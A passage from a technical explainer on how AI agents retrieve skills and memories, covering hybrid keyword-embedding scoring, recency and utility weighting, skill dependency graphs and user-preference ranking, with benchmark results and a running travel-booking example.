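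Suppose λ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. For Maya's train request, plan-rail-trip might have rescaled scores of 0.9 for meaning and 1 for words, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Read-timetable might score 0.6 for meaning, but it scores 0 for words because it shares no content words with the request. Its total is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the harness drops it, even though plan-rail-trip depends on it.

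A relevance threshold may let irrelevant skills through if the harness rescales scores separately for each query, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. The best embedding match then always gets 1, so its combined relevance is at least λ. With the settings above, some skill would pass the threshold even if Maya asked for a poem about cats. Rescaling against fixed bounds avoids this, as does applying the threshold to the cosine similarity itself. Kang and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.30 in one experiment, but typical cosine values differ between embedding models, so a developer who changes the model has to choose the threshold again.

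A popular alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the positions in the two lists. Each skill gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each list, and the harness adds the two numbers. A skill ranked first by embeddings and third by BM25 gets 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. A skill ranked second by embeddings and first by BM25 gets 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325, so it ranks higher overall, no matter how far ahead the first skill was in embedding similarity.

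Sun and colleagues measured the effect of combining BM25 and embedding results by rank, which discards the distance between scores. Adding BM25 this way helped when embeddings had ranked the right skill too low, but it also displaced right skills that embeddings had clearly placed first. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, leaving a benefit of 1.3 points. When they added standardised scores instead, the benefit from BM25 was 4.3 points. The right skill came first for 67.2% of requests instead of 62.4%, while the share of right skills in the top ten barely changed. The improvement therefore matters mainly for agents that act on the first result rather than reading all ten.

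### Recency and importance

To take account of a memory's age, the search used by the simulated characters in *Generative Agents* added recency and importance to relevance (cosine similarity):

```
score   = recency + importance + relevance
recency = 0.995 ^ (hours since the memory was last retrieved)
```

The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). The harness rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 every hour, so it halves in about 138 hours, or just under six days.

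Suppose a real embedding model scores the two facts about Maya close together for the query "Where does Maya live?" In September, the assistant retrieved the Lyon fact for an earlier trip. Yesterday, a search about her move returned only the Porto fact.

| | Lyon fact | Porto fact |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hours since last retrieval | 2,000 | 24 |
| Recency | about 0.00004 | 0.887 |
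| Similarity + recency | 0.82 | 1.67 |

If the two facts are equally important, Porto ranks well above Lyon, although Lyon matches the query better. Rescaling can change this in a very small store. If these were the only two memories, Lyon would get 1 for relevance and 0 for recency, Porto would get the reverse, and they would tie. In a larger store whose least similar memory scored 0.42, Porto's rescaled relevance would be 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. Before importance is counted, Porto would then score 1.90 and Lyon 1.

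This correct ranking may not last, because recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval. An outdated memory keeps a high recency score as long as searches keep returning it. Suppose the assistant retrieves two facts at a time. Every question about where Maya lives then returns both facts and resets their recency to the same value, so Lyon, the outdated answer, ranks first again on similarity.

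Measuring age from the date a memory was written, or re-sorting the results by that date, would put Porto ahead. But age is a poor guide to whether a memory is still true or useful. If Maya last travelled by train in June, plan-rail-trip has a recency of almost zero, although it works as well as before. A half-life of six days may suit characters who live through every simulated hour, but it is short for an assistant that someone uses once a month.

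### Scoring by past success

Some systems record how earlier tasks turned out and use the results in ranking memories, because a memory can be recent and match the request without ever having helped.

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, describe an agent that arranges skills into a plan according to what each needs and produces. To choose the skills, it looks up the most similar past episodes that succeeded and counts which skills appeared in them:

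```
score(s) = λ × direct(s) + (1 − λ) × past(s)
past(s)  = (1 / Z) × Σ ρⱼ × freq(s, episode j)
```

Direct(s) is the share an ordinary search gives to skill s, and the shares of all skills add up to 1. ρⱼ measures how closely episode j resembles the current task, and freq is how often the skill appeared in that episode. Dividing by Z makes the shares from past episodes add up to 1 as well. By default, λ is 0.5, the sum covers five episodes, and the three highest-scoring skills go into the plan.

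For Maya's request, suppose the store holds two successful train trips, with ρ values of 0.6 and 0.4. Both used plan-rail-trip and read-timetable once, and the second also used write-itinerary. The sums are 1 for plan-rail-trip, 1 for read-timetable and 0.4 for write-itinerary, so Z is 2.4.

| Skill | Direct | Past | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan-rail-trip | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| read-timetable | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
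| write-itinerary | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| book-cheapest-flight | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |

Read-timetable moves from last place to second because it was part of every similar trip. Book-cheapest-flight falls from second to last.

GraSP also estimates whether the search as a whole deserves trust. It calculates a raw confidence from four quantities: how similar the past episodes are, how well the direct and past shares agree, how far the top skill leads the second, and how much of the goal the chosen skills cover. It then mixes this with the success rate of earlier tasks that had about the same raw confidence:

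```
confidence = 0.7 × raw confidence + 0.3 × past success rate at that level
```

If the raw confidence is 0.6 but only 30% of such tasks succeeded, the adjusted confidence is 0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51. GraSP abandons the plan if the result is below 0.40 and lets the model work step by step. It runs the plan normally above 0.65, and allows extra repair attempts in between. This test is more informative than a similarity threshold because developers can check it against actual outcomes.

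With DeepSeek V3.2, adding past episodes to a plain skill agent raised its average score by 1.6 points in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and by 1.5 points in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The agent also received a written summary of the episodes, so the ranking formula can account for only part of these small gains.

MemRL keeps a running estimate of each memory's value instead of counting appearances. In this system, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe, a memory consists of a past task, a record of what the agent did, and a number Q, its learned utility. A search first discards memories whose similarity is below a threshold. It then ranks the remainder by similarity and utility together, standardising each so that neither dominates because of its scale:

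```
score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q
new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)
```

The second line runs after the task, for every memory that was in the model's context. The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the estimate. If plan-rail-trip has a Q of 0.5 and α is 0.2, a success (reward 1) raises Q to 0.6 and a failure (reward 0) lowers it to 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best. When the agent ranked memories by similarity alone, it stopped improving because it could not filter out those that looked relevant but didn't help. Too much weight on utility made results unstable and led the agent to choose memories that had little to do with the task. In another test, three memories worked better than one or five.

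The agent attempted the same set of tasks, which were of four kinds, ten times. In the last round MemRL averaged 77.2% success, compared with 73.6% for MemP, the strongest rival memory system, and 67.9% for plain similarity search. Repeating tasks raises the score of any system that learns from its own attempts, so the test on new tasks is more useful. With its memory frozen, MemRL solved 79.4% of the new tasks, compared with 76.5% for similarity search and 70.9% for no memory. Most of the benefit on new tasks came from having relevant memories, and choosing them by utility added about three points.

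### Credit assignment and new memories

When an episode succeeds, MemRL raises the utility of every memory in the context, including any that the model ignored. GraSP likewise credits any skill that ran in a successful episode, even if the episode would have succeeded without it. Zhang and colleagues list credit assignment, the problem of working out which item deserves the credit, as a limitation.

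Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in Q but can't remove a systematic error. Over time, a memory's Q approaches the average reward on the tasks it is retrieved for, so it reflects how difficult those tasks are as well as how much the memory helps. Suppose the assistant retrieves write-itinerary for weekend trips that succeed 95% of the time with or without it, and plan-rail-trip for difficult journeys that succeed 60% of the time with it and 30% without. Write-itinerary ends up with a Q of 0.95 and plan-rail-trip with 0.60, although only plan-rail-trip made a difference. The same problem arose with GPT-6 Luna's notes.

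Zhang and colleagues report that tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time when their memories had the lowest utilities (Q) and 88.1% of the time when they had the highest. Q therefore predicts success well, but easy tasks could account for much of the pattern.

The reset in Continual-ARC measures the effect of a whole memory, but not of each item in it. To measure each item's effect, Zhang and colleagues suggest Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an item's effect over all combinations of the others. Three items have eight combinations, and each combination needs at least one run. A coding agent with automatic tests could do this occasionally, but Maya's assistant couldn't, because each run would require her to travel to Lisbon.

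New memories have the opposite problem, since they have no successes to count. In GraSP's formula, a skill written yesterday has a past share of zero. With λ at 0.5, its score is half its direct share, however well it fits the request. If that score doesn't put it in the top three, the skill doesn't run, so it can't appear in a successful episode and its past share stays at zero. Book-cheapest-flight also has a past share of zero for train requests. Its low ranking is correct because it is unsuitable for them, but the formula penalizes untried skills in the same way.

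In MemRL, whether the agent tries a new memory depends on the memory's starting Q value. If the value is low, the agent retrieves older memories instead. If it is high, the agent will try the new memory and learn from the result. Reinforcement learning has long used high starting values, or a temporary bonus for rarely tried options, to make an agent explore. This exploration causes some failures on real tasks, which are easier to accept in a game than in a booking system.

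### Measurements on large skill collections

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark from 16,129 public skills and tested BM25 and 18 embedding models on 6,006 of them. They scored each ranking out of 100, giving more credit when the right skills came near the top. BM25 scored 51.7, and the best embedding model not trained to find skills, a small one called Harrier, scored 70.3. Size was a poor guide to quality, as a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.0, below a version of Harrier with 270 million. After training on pairs of requests and skills, their own small model reached 81.1 and a larger one 86.4.

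Part of that improvement is specific to the benchmark. Language models wrote its training and test requests from the skills' names and descriptions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the small trained model's reciprocal rank was 17.7 points higher than the untrained version's on Kang and colleagues' requests, but only 5.5 points higher on requests from another benchmark. Kang and colleagues' requests are also long, with a median of 170 words, while Maya's request has nine.

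Requests that needed several skills were much harder. The untrained model ranked every needed skill in its top ten for 83.8% of requests that needed one skill, 25.8% of those that needed two, and 1.8% of those that needed three. Training raised the three-skill figure to 42.1%. A single query embedding has to represent several needs at once, so it makes sense to split the request into separate queries, as SkillFlow does.

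Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed measurement of what each part of a search contributes. They added each part alone to an embedding model and also removed it from the complete system. The table gives the gains in points of reciprocal rank on the pool of 111,247 skills.

| Part of the search | Untrained model, alone | Untrained, in full system | Trained model, alone | Trained, in full system |
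|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Model-written skill descriptions added to the query | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Model-written requests added to each skill | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Removing what all skills' embeddings share | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Training the embedding model added more than any of these, at 12.9 points alone and 8.8 in the full system. It also made some of the other parts nearly redundant. Skill embeddings share a component that reflects the general style of such documents and doesn't help tell them apart. Removing it helped the untrained model a good deal, but training had already removed most of it. BM25 remained useful because nothing else in the system dealt with dilution. The gain reported for a technique can therefore depend on which embedding model it was added to.

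In the second row of the table, a language model reads the request and describes a skill that would solve it, and the harness moves the query's embedding towards that description. This helps because the description supplies words that the right skill contains and the request lacks. When Sun and colleagues deleted those words, the benefit fell by 3.1 points, while deleting other words of similar rarity reduced it by 0.1. The method therefore does little when a request already resembles the skill, and it slightly lowered Sun and colleagues' results on Kang and colleagues' requests. The benefit also varied by benchmark in *Imagine Before Acting*, whose version of the method found 0.2 points more of the right skills on Kang and colleagues' benchmark and 8.7 points more on SkillNet-Gym. The method also requires a call to a language model before every search.

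A better ranking doesn't always improve an agent's work. Li and colleagues tested SkillFlow on 65 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that includes skills written for each task, and added those skills to the library. GPT-5 mini's success rate was 9.2% without skills, 16.4% with SkillFlow and 19.5% when it received the right skills directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 6.7%, 17.4% and 30.3%, so imperfect retrieval lowered its success rate much more. In the last stage of the funnel, a model selects up to five of the ten skills from the second reranker. This stage had no measurable effect on success, since GPT-5 mini did about as well when given all ten.

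On 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which has no matching skills, GPT-5 mini solved 34.8% without retrieval and 31.8% with it. The difference is within the noise, even though the agent used the retrieved skills on 70% of tasks. Kang and colleagues also found almost no change on Terminal-Bench when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to three skills above the 0.30 threshold. Its score went from 65.5% to 65.8%, though the average cost of an attempt fell from $0.86 to $0.78.

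Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the library. Of the skills written for SkillsBench, 33% came with scripts the agent could run, compared with 13% of the public skills. The SkillsBench skills were not longer than the public ones.

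## Following links from one skill to the others it needs

In the hybrid search example, Maya's train request retrieved plan-rail-trip but not read-timetable, the skill that plan-rail-trip needs. Any search that scores each skill separately against the request is prone to this mistake.

*Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prerequisite gap. The system, released in April 2026, stores skills as nodes in a graph and the links between them as edges. A search first finds skills that match the request, then follows edges to related skills.

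### Building the graph

The software reads each skill's file to find its inputs and outputs, and a language model fills in any that the file leaves out. When one skill's outputs overlap enough with another's inputs, the software adds a dependency edge from the first skill to the second. For example, read-timetable outputs departures and arrivals, which plan-rail-trip takes as input, so the edge runs from read-timetable to plan-rail-trip.

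A language model adds the other edges. Comparing every pair in a library of 1,000 skills would take about 500,000 judgements, so the software selects at most eight likely matches for each skill, using shared words, embedding similarity, and inputs and outputs. The model gives each selected pair one of four labels or leaves it unlinked.

| Edge type | Meaning | Forward weight | Reverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
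| Dependency | one skill produces something the other uses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Workflow | the skills are steps in a common sequence | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Semantic | the skills belong to the same narrow group | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Alternative | the skills do the same job in different ways | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The weights control how much of a skill's score passes along an edge in its stored direction (forward) and against it (reverse).

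The resulting graph is sparse. It had 173 edges for 200 skills, and 59 skills had no edges, so following links could not lead to or from those skills.

### Spreading scores with personalised PageRank

A search starts by combining embedding and keyword scores, as in other hybrid searches. It keeps the five best skills as seeds and rescales their scores to add up to 1. It then spreads these scores through the graph using personalised PageRank. The original PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, gives a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. The personalised version keeps returning part of the score to the seeds, so the results stay close to them. HippoRAG, a 2024 memory system, had already used this method to search a graph of stored knowledge, but it followed edges only in their stored direction.

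```
s(v)    = r × seed(v) + (1 − r) × Σ s(u) × T(u, v)
T(u, v) = weight from u to v / total weight leaving u
```

Here s(v) is the score of skill v, and the sum covers every skill u connected to v. The restart weight r is the share of the score that returns to the seeds in each round. The software repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

Suppose Maya's store has only the edge from read-timetable to plan-rail-trip, all the seed weight is on plan-rail-trip, and r is 0.5. With reverse edges, each skill passes its whole outgoing share to the other:

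```
plan-rail-trip = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × read-timetable
read-timetable = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × plan-rail-trip
```

The scores start at 1 for plan-rail-trip and 0 for read-timetable. They become 0.5 and 0.5 after the first round, 0.75 and 0.25 after the second, and 0.625 and 0.375 after the third. They settle at 0.667 and 0.333, so read-timetable ends with a substantial score even though it doesn't match the request.

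Forward dependency edges lead from a skill to the skills that use its output, but an agent looking for prerequisites needs to go the other way. With forward edges only, read-timetable scores 0 because it has no seed weight and no edge leads to it. With reverse edges added and Graph-of-Skills' default restart weight of 0.2, the original match would score 0.556 and read-timetable 0.444. A higher restart weight would keep more of the score on the original match.

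Edge weights matter once a skill has several links. If we add a workflow edge from plan-rail-trip to write-itinerary and set r back to 0.5, the edges leaving plan-rail-trip have weights of 1.0 to read-timetable and 0.7 to write-itinerary. Read-timetable then receives 59% of the outgoing score and write-itinerary 41%. Their final scores are 0.196 and 0.137, so the prerequisite ranks ahead of the optional next step.

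The software then reranks the skills by adding a bonus for direct matches between the request and fields such as a skill's name and description. It copies the highest-ranked skills into the context until it reaches a limit of eight skills or 12,000 characters. Each skill can take up to 2,400 characters, so five long ones reach the character limit, and an irrelevant skill near the top can take the place of one the agent needs.

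### Results on SkillsBench and ALFWorld

SkillsBench has 87 technical tasks, such as checking whether a power grid can meet demand, across 11 fields. To find skills for these tasks, Liu and colleagues searched a library of 1,000. Automatic tests grade the agent's work, and the scores below are average rewards as percentages. ALFWorld, the simulated household, has 140 tasks, such as cooling an apple and putting it on a countertop. Its scores are the percentage of tasks completed.

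| Benchmark | Model | All skills available | Embedding search | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| SkillsBench | MiniMax M2.7 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| SkillsBench | GPT-5.2 Codex | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax M2.7 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.2 Codex | 89.3 | 92.9 | 93.6 |

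Graph-of-Skills came first in all six rows, but some of its leads are tiny. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.2 Codex, it beat embedding search by one task in 140. On SkillsBench with MiniMax M2.7, it beat the full library by little more than one task in 87. Liu and colleagues ran each setting only twice and relied on the consistency of the pattern rather than testing individual differences for statistical significance.

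Embedding search scored below the full library for every model on SkillsBench, but this particular search seems to have been unusually poor. For a task about counting pedestrians in a video, it returned skills for Google Classroom and Salesforce. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) later found that it ranked a correct skill in its top five 10.8% of the time on SkillsBench, compared with 78.2% for *SkillDAG*'s own embedding search, which also ignored links at this stage. Beating the weaker search is therefore not much evidence that links help.

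Removing parts of Graph-of-Skills gives better evidence on whether following links helps. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench, the full system scored 34.4. It scored 29.3 without the graph, a drop of four or five tasks, and 26.7 without keyword search and reranking. Choosing good starting skills therefore mattered at least as much as following links from them.

Spreading scores only along forward edges reduced the result by 9.1 points, to 25.3, lower than with no graph. Score flowed to skills that use the matching skill's output, and these took up space in the limited bundle. A dependency edge normally carries equal weight in both directions, so this experiment compares two-way with one-way spreading and doesn't show that reverse edges alone would work better.

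Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval alone on a library of 200 skills, keeping the seeds and the bundle size fixed. The full method found 57.5% of the needed skills that were in the library, compared with 54.2% without a graph and 49.0% with forward edges only. The 3.3-point gain from the graph has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.6 points, so it is probably real but may be very small. Adding the direct prerequisites of each seed gave no gain on this measure. Spreading scores over the edges built from inputs and outputs alone gave none either, so the gain depended on the edges that the language model had labelled.

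The graph looks better when measured by how often the search returned both of two needed skills joined by a dependency edge. The full method did so 65.4% of the time, compared with 48.1% without a graph. But this measure only counts pairs that the graph links, so it favours a method that follows those links.

Graph-of-Skills outperformed making every skill available only in larger libraries. With 200 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 32.5 with the full library and 32.1 with Graph-of-Skills. Graph-of-Skills led by 5.4 points with 500 skills, 7.0 with 1,000 and 4.6 with 2,000. An agent can apparently search 200 skills well enough by itself.

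On one SkillsBench task, the agent had to group seismic signals by the earthquake that caused them. With the whole library available, it opened five relevant skills and passed. Graph-of-Skills returned three of the five and an irrelevant one for detecting floods, and the agent scored zero. Both missing skills were for obtaining seismic data. Following links can't help if the necessary skills have no useful links or are left out of the bundle it returns.

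### "Which skill matches?" and "What comes next?"

Kolluru and Sportsman (August 2026) found in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* that filling most of the agent's list with graph neighbours made retrieval less accurate. They built a graph with labelled edges and a hybrid ranker for a library of 690 skills, and tested them on 117 requests with one correct skill each. When the agent could see six skills, the ranker's top six included the correct one for 74.4% of requests. Keeping only the ranker's first choice and filling the other five places with that skill's neighbours in the graph reduced this to 63.2%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007).

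The graph did badly because 98.6% of the pairs it linked were already neighbours by embedding similarity. To keep costs down, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to label links only between each skill and its eight nearest neighbours. It could describe how two similar skills were related, but it was never given pairs with dissimilar descriptions, which are the ones a graph most needs to connect. In 22 of the 30 cases where the ranker's top six missed the correct skill, no path of three links or fewer led to that skill from the ranker's first choice.

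Graph-of-Skills avoids part of this problem by also matching inputs and outputs, which can link skills whose descriptions have nothing in common. More importantly, the two studies measured different things. Kolluru and Sportsman asked which skill matches a request. For Maya, that is plan-rail-trip, which a ranker can find. Finding read-timetable requires asking what plan-rail-trip needs. Kolluru and Sportsman's test gives no credit for supplying a prerequisite, and counts it as a failure if the prerequisite displaces the one correct skill.

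They also considered a related question that a graph might answer better, "What comes next?" Suppose a task needs n skills in order, each search finds the right skill with probability p, and each link leads to the right next skill with probability q:

```
searching every time            = pⁿ
searching once, following links = p × qⁿ⁻¹
```

Following a link to the next skill is better than searching for it if the link is more likely to lead to the correct skill. Kolluru and Sportsman's ranker placed the correct skill in its top five 73.5% of the time, and in a small sample, 67% to 83% of the links that depend on direction were at least plausible. At these rates, searching for each of three skills would find all three 40% of the time, while searching for the first and following links to the other two would succeed 33% to 51% of the time. Kolluru and Sportsman had no data on real sequences of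 skills, so they left open which method is better.

If the agent searches with the user's original words, p is probably lower than 73.5% for prerequisites, which would favour the graph. But an agent can read the skill it has found and write a better query. For example, step 2 of plan-rail-trip names read-timetable, so a search for that exact name would find it easily. Links are therefore most useful when a skill's text doesn't name what it needs, or when the harness retrieves everything before the agent starts work.

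### Letting the agent use and edit the graph

SkillDAG (Bai et al.) lets the agent search the graph at any point during a task. Each search returns three lists: the five skills closest to the query by embedding similarity, the skills within two links of those, and any skills that conflict with them. The agent sees the type of each link and decides which skills to open, whereas Graph-of-Skills combines everything into one ranking.

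SkillDAG also has a good way of finding links between skills with dissimilar descriptions. It computes two embeddings for each skill, one of what the skill does and one of what it needs. A language model describes the needs by generating some tasks that would use the skill and summarising what must be in place beforehand. For plan-rail-trip, the summary might be "departure and arrival times for the route", which is close to the description of read-timetable. Another model then labels the likely pairs.

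The agent can add, delete or relabel links as it works. It first previews the change, along with the existing links and past edits for that pair of skills, then commits it with a reason. One experience is enough to justify an edit. The software blocks circular prerequisites and doesn't let a pair have both a conflict link and a positive link. It also keeps a history so edits can be undone.

With MiniMax M2.7, SkillDAG completed 94 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks and Graph-of-Skills completed 74. Bai and colleagues also tested SkillDAG with parts switched off. The agent completed 87 tasks when it could search by embedding similarity but saw no links, 89 when it also saw the links, and 94 when it could also make edits. So 13 of the 20 extra tasks seem to come from the way the agent searches, two from the original links and five from the edits. SkillDAG used 2.43 times as many input tokens as Graph-of-Skills.

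On SkillsBench, SkillDAG scored 27.3 with MiniMax M2.7, 8.6 points above Graph-of-Skills. With GPT-5.2 Codex, it scored 36.8 and beat Graph-of-Skills by 2.4 points, but the two systems tied at 93.6% on ALFWorld.

Edits made during one set of tasks may also help with others. Bai and colleagues let agents edit the graph during 420 ALFWorld tasks, then switched editing off and tested the edited graph on 140 other tasks. MiniMax M2.7 completed 94 with the edited graph and 91 with the original, and GPT-5.2 Codex completed four more with the edited graph. Both gains are small enough to be noise.

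### Learning links from past tasks

*SE-GoS* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the graph from records of finished tasks, without asking the agent to judge which skills belong together. The records show which skills each search returned, which the agent used and how well the task went. Suppose a search starts from plan-rail-trip, the agent finds read-timetable by browsing the library, and the task succeeds. The software then adds a workflow edge from plan-rail-trip to read-timetable, so the next search can follow it.

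The software also halves the weight of similarity edges leading to a skill that searches returned for at least two tasks but no agent used. When an agent uses a skill in a task that at least partly succeeds, the software adds weight to every edge leading to that skill, except edges that mark pairs to avoid. A language model rewrites the search descriptions of skills that agents used in failed tasks even though the search had ranked them too low.

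DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 59.4 on SkillsBench using SE-GoS after one update, compared with 52.4 using the original Graph-of-Skills and 55.3 using SkillDAG. SE-GoS starts from a simpler graph, built from shared words, which scored 50.8 before any updates. Changing only the weights raised this to 57.3, more than adding edges (54.1) or rewriting descriptions (53.6).

These scores come from the same tasks that supplied the records, so the graph could have adapted specifically to those tasks. Fu and colleagues checked this by updating the graph from 50 tasks and testing it on the other 37. The updated graph scored 58.3, compared with 52.9 for the original Graph-of-Skills. The difference is only two tasks, but it suggests that some of the improvement carries over to new tasks.

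More updates didn't keep improving the score, which fell from 59.8 after the second update to 54.0 after the third, as the number of edges grew from 863 to 1,502. Fu and colleagues suggest that later updates may mostly reinforce the rankings produced by earlier ones. Some of the drop could also be noise, since there were only two attempts per task and no significance tests.

The updates never produced a dependency edge. The rule for adding one required that an agent use two skills in order and succeed, and that the outputs of one match the inputs of the other. Only about a third of the 1,000 skills listed inputs or outputs, and no pair met the rule. The records can show that an agent used one skill before another, but not whether it had to. An agent that always checks the weather before booking a train would leave the same pattern as one that needs the weather report to book.

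*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) links all the skills and steps from one episode with a hyperedge, an edge that can join more than two nodes. It doesn't try to learn which skill depends on which. For a new task, it finds past episodes with a similar description or similar steps, then ranks skills by how many of those episodes they appear in. If read-timetable appears in all three of Maya's earlier train trips and write-itinerary in only one, read-timetable ranks higher.

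Unlike GraSP, which counts only successful episodes, HyperSkill also includes failed ones and extracts warnings from them about what went wrong. Many of its skills are general advice, such as checking a claim against several sources, so two skills can appear in the same episode without one needing the other's output.

With GPT-4o, HyperSkill raised success on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, from 32.7% without memory to 44.2%. The best competing memory system reached 41.9%. In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xu and colleagues replaced the links with plain embedding search. Success fell from 52.0% to 41.0% on xBench and from 50.6% to 44.7% on WebWalkerQA, two other agent benchmarks, but only from 37.0% to 35.8% on GAIA. The benefit of the links therefore varies a lot between benchmarks. Neither model is recent, and HyperSkill needs a history of episodes before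 its counts become informative.

### Testing links before using them

*CaSKG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests some of its edges before a search can use them. For a proposed edge from read-timetable to plan-rail-trip, a language model reads the skills' descriptions and predicts whether plan-rail-trip would work less well if read-timetable were missing, whether an unrelated skill could replace it, and whether the order could be reversed. The system doesn't run the skills to check these predictions, although its full name contains the word "causal".

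Each answer is a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score supports the edge. Scores above 0.5 count as support and the rest as opposition, and scores further from 0.5 count for more:

```
evidence   = 2 × |score − 0.5|
confidence = (1 + support) / (2 + support + opposition)
```

If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the support is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.2, and the confidence is 3.2 / 4.2 = 0.76. CaSKG keeps high-confidence edges at full weight, lowers the weight of uncertain ones and removes low-confidence ones. It also keeps some untested edges at a low weight.

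Across six models, CaSKG completed an average of 86.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.0% for Graph-of-Skills. On ScienceWorld, CaSKG's average score was 80.5 and Graph-of-Skills' was 72.6. CaSKG did better with every model on both benchmarks.

Testing the edges accounts for little of CaSKG's gain over Graph-of-Skills. With MiniMax M2.7 and 1,000 skills, CaSKG considered 9,937 possible edges, tested 500 and kept 3,292, so about 85% of the edges it used were untested. It completed 73.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.6% for Graph-of-Skills. Keeping all 9,937 edges without any tests lowered CaSKG's rate to 71.4%, a loss of three tasks. Proposing edges in several ways mattered more than testing them, since the rate fell to 67.1% when CaSKG proposed edges only from embedding similarity and still tested 500.

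The 63.6% figure is also a reason to be careful when comparing results between papers. Liu and colleagues reported 54.3% for Graph-of-Skills with the same model and benchmark, and Bai and colleagues got 52.9% when they ran it themselves. A ten-point difference between papers may come from how each team set up the agent.

### Where wrong links lead

Suppose the graph contains a false dependency edge from book-cheapest-flight to plan-rail-trip. Plan-rail-trip now divides its outgoing score equally between two skills, so read-timetable's score falls from 0.333 in the two-skill example to 0.167, and book-cheapest-flight also gets 0.167. If only two skills fit in the context, read-timetable, the real prerequisite, may lose its place to a skill for booking flights.

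Poor retrieval can leave an agent worse off than no retrieval. In Li and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 72.9% of tasks with the whole skill library available but only 60.7% with Graph-of-Skills. The links may not have caused the drop, since embedding search without links did even worse, at 55.0%. With CaSKG, the model completed 75.7%.

An edge can also join the right skills but have the wrong label or direction. In a sample of 40 edges from a stricter version of the Graph-of-Skills graph, every pair was related, but six had the wrong type and therefore the wrong weights. Kolluru and Sportsman found contradictory directions in 8.5% of their linked pairs. Reversing a dependency edge doesn't change the scores in Graph-of-Skills, because the forward and reverse weights are equal. A reversed edge matters much more if the agent uses it to decide what to do first. For example,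 Maya's assistant might try to write her itinerary before finding a train.

Some mistakes also make later correction harder. SE-GoS marks two skills as a pair to avoid after a single failed task in which an agent used both, provided that no successful task has used both and no other edge joins them. Suppose Maya's first train trip falls through because of a strike, after the assistant has used plan-rail-trip and read-timetable together. The software could then mark the two skills as a pair to avoid. On her next request, it would put plan-rail-trip in the bundle and leave out read-timetable. The software can remove the mark only after two successful tasks that use both skills, but the assistant now has to find read-timetable without the search's help.

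## Adding the user's preferences to the score

Links can lead a search from plan-rail-trip to read-timetable, but they can't show whether Maya wants to travel by train. Suppose she writes, "Book me a trip to Lisbon next Friday." Her request resembles book-cheapest-flight more than plan-rail-trip because the flight skill also mentions booking. But Maya dislikes flying and has taken the train on all her earlier trips. Another user might send the same sentence and want the cheapest flight. A search that compares skills only with the request returns the same skill to both users.

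*Beyond Task-Only Matching* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) gives the example of a student and a business traveller who both ask for a trip to Shanghai. The student needs a skill for budget travel, and the business traveller needs one for luxury itineraries. Users can differ in hard limits as well as in taste. If a skill pays through a service that doesn't operate in the user's country, it is useless to them however well it matches their request.

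A search can allow for this by adding user fit, a number for how well a skill suits a particular user, apart from how well it matches the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, work out when this can help. Let z be the probability that a user prefers the train to the flight:

```
same choice for everyone = max(average z, 1 − average z)
best choice for each user = average of max(z, 1 − z)
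```

If z is 0.9 for half the users and 0.2 for the rest, the average is 0.55, so offering everyone the train pleases 55% of them. Choosing separately for each user pleases 85%. But if z is 0.9 for half and 0.6 for the rest, both methods offer everyone the train and please 75%. Knowing the user helps only when users disagree about which option is better. The calculation assumes that the system knows each user's z, and finding that out is most of the difficulty.

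### How PSGM finds and scores skills

The Preference-Aligned Skill Evolution Graph Memory (PSGM), released in May 2026, includes fit to the user in its ranking formula. It is a graph whose nodes are users, skills, tools, scenarios and records of past tasks. Its edges record relationships such as who owns a skill and which skills complement or conflict with each other. Zhang and colleagues also train the agent's model by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for general quality and for fit to the user.

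A search first finds the skills whose embeddings are most similar to the request. From each of these, it follows an edge to the user who owns the skill, then adds all of that user's other skills to the list of candidates. The owner may be someone other than the person making the request. If Maya's search finds book-cheapest-flight and that skill belongs to a user called Tom, the search also adds the rest of Tom's skills. It adds Maya's own skills only if at least one of them matches the request.

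PSGM then scores every candidate:

```
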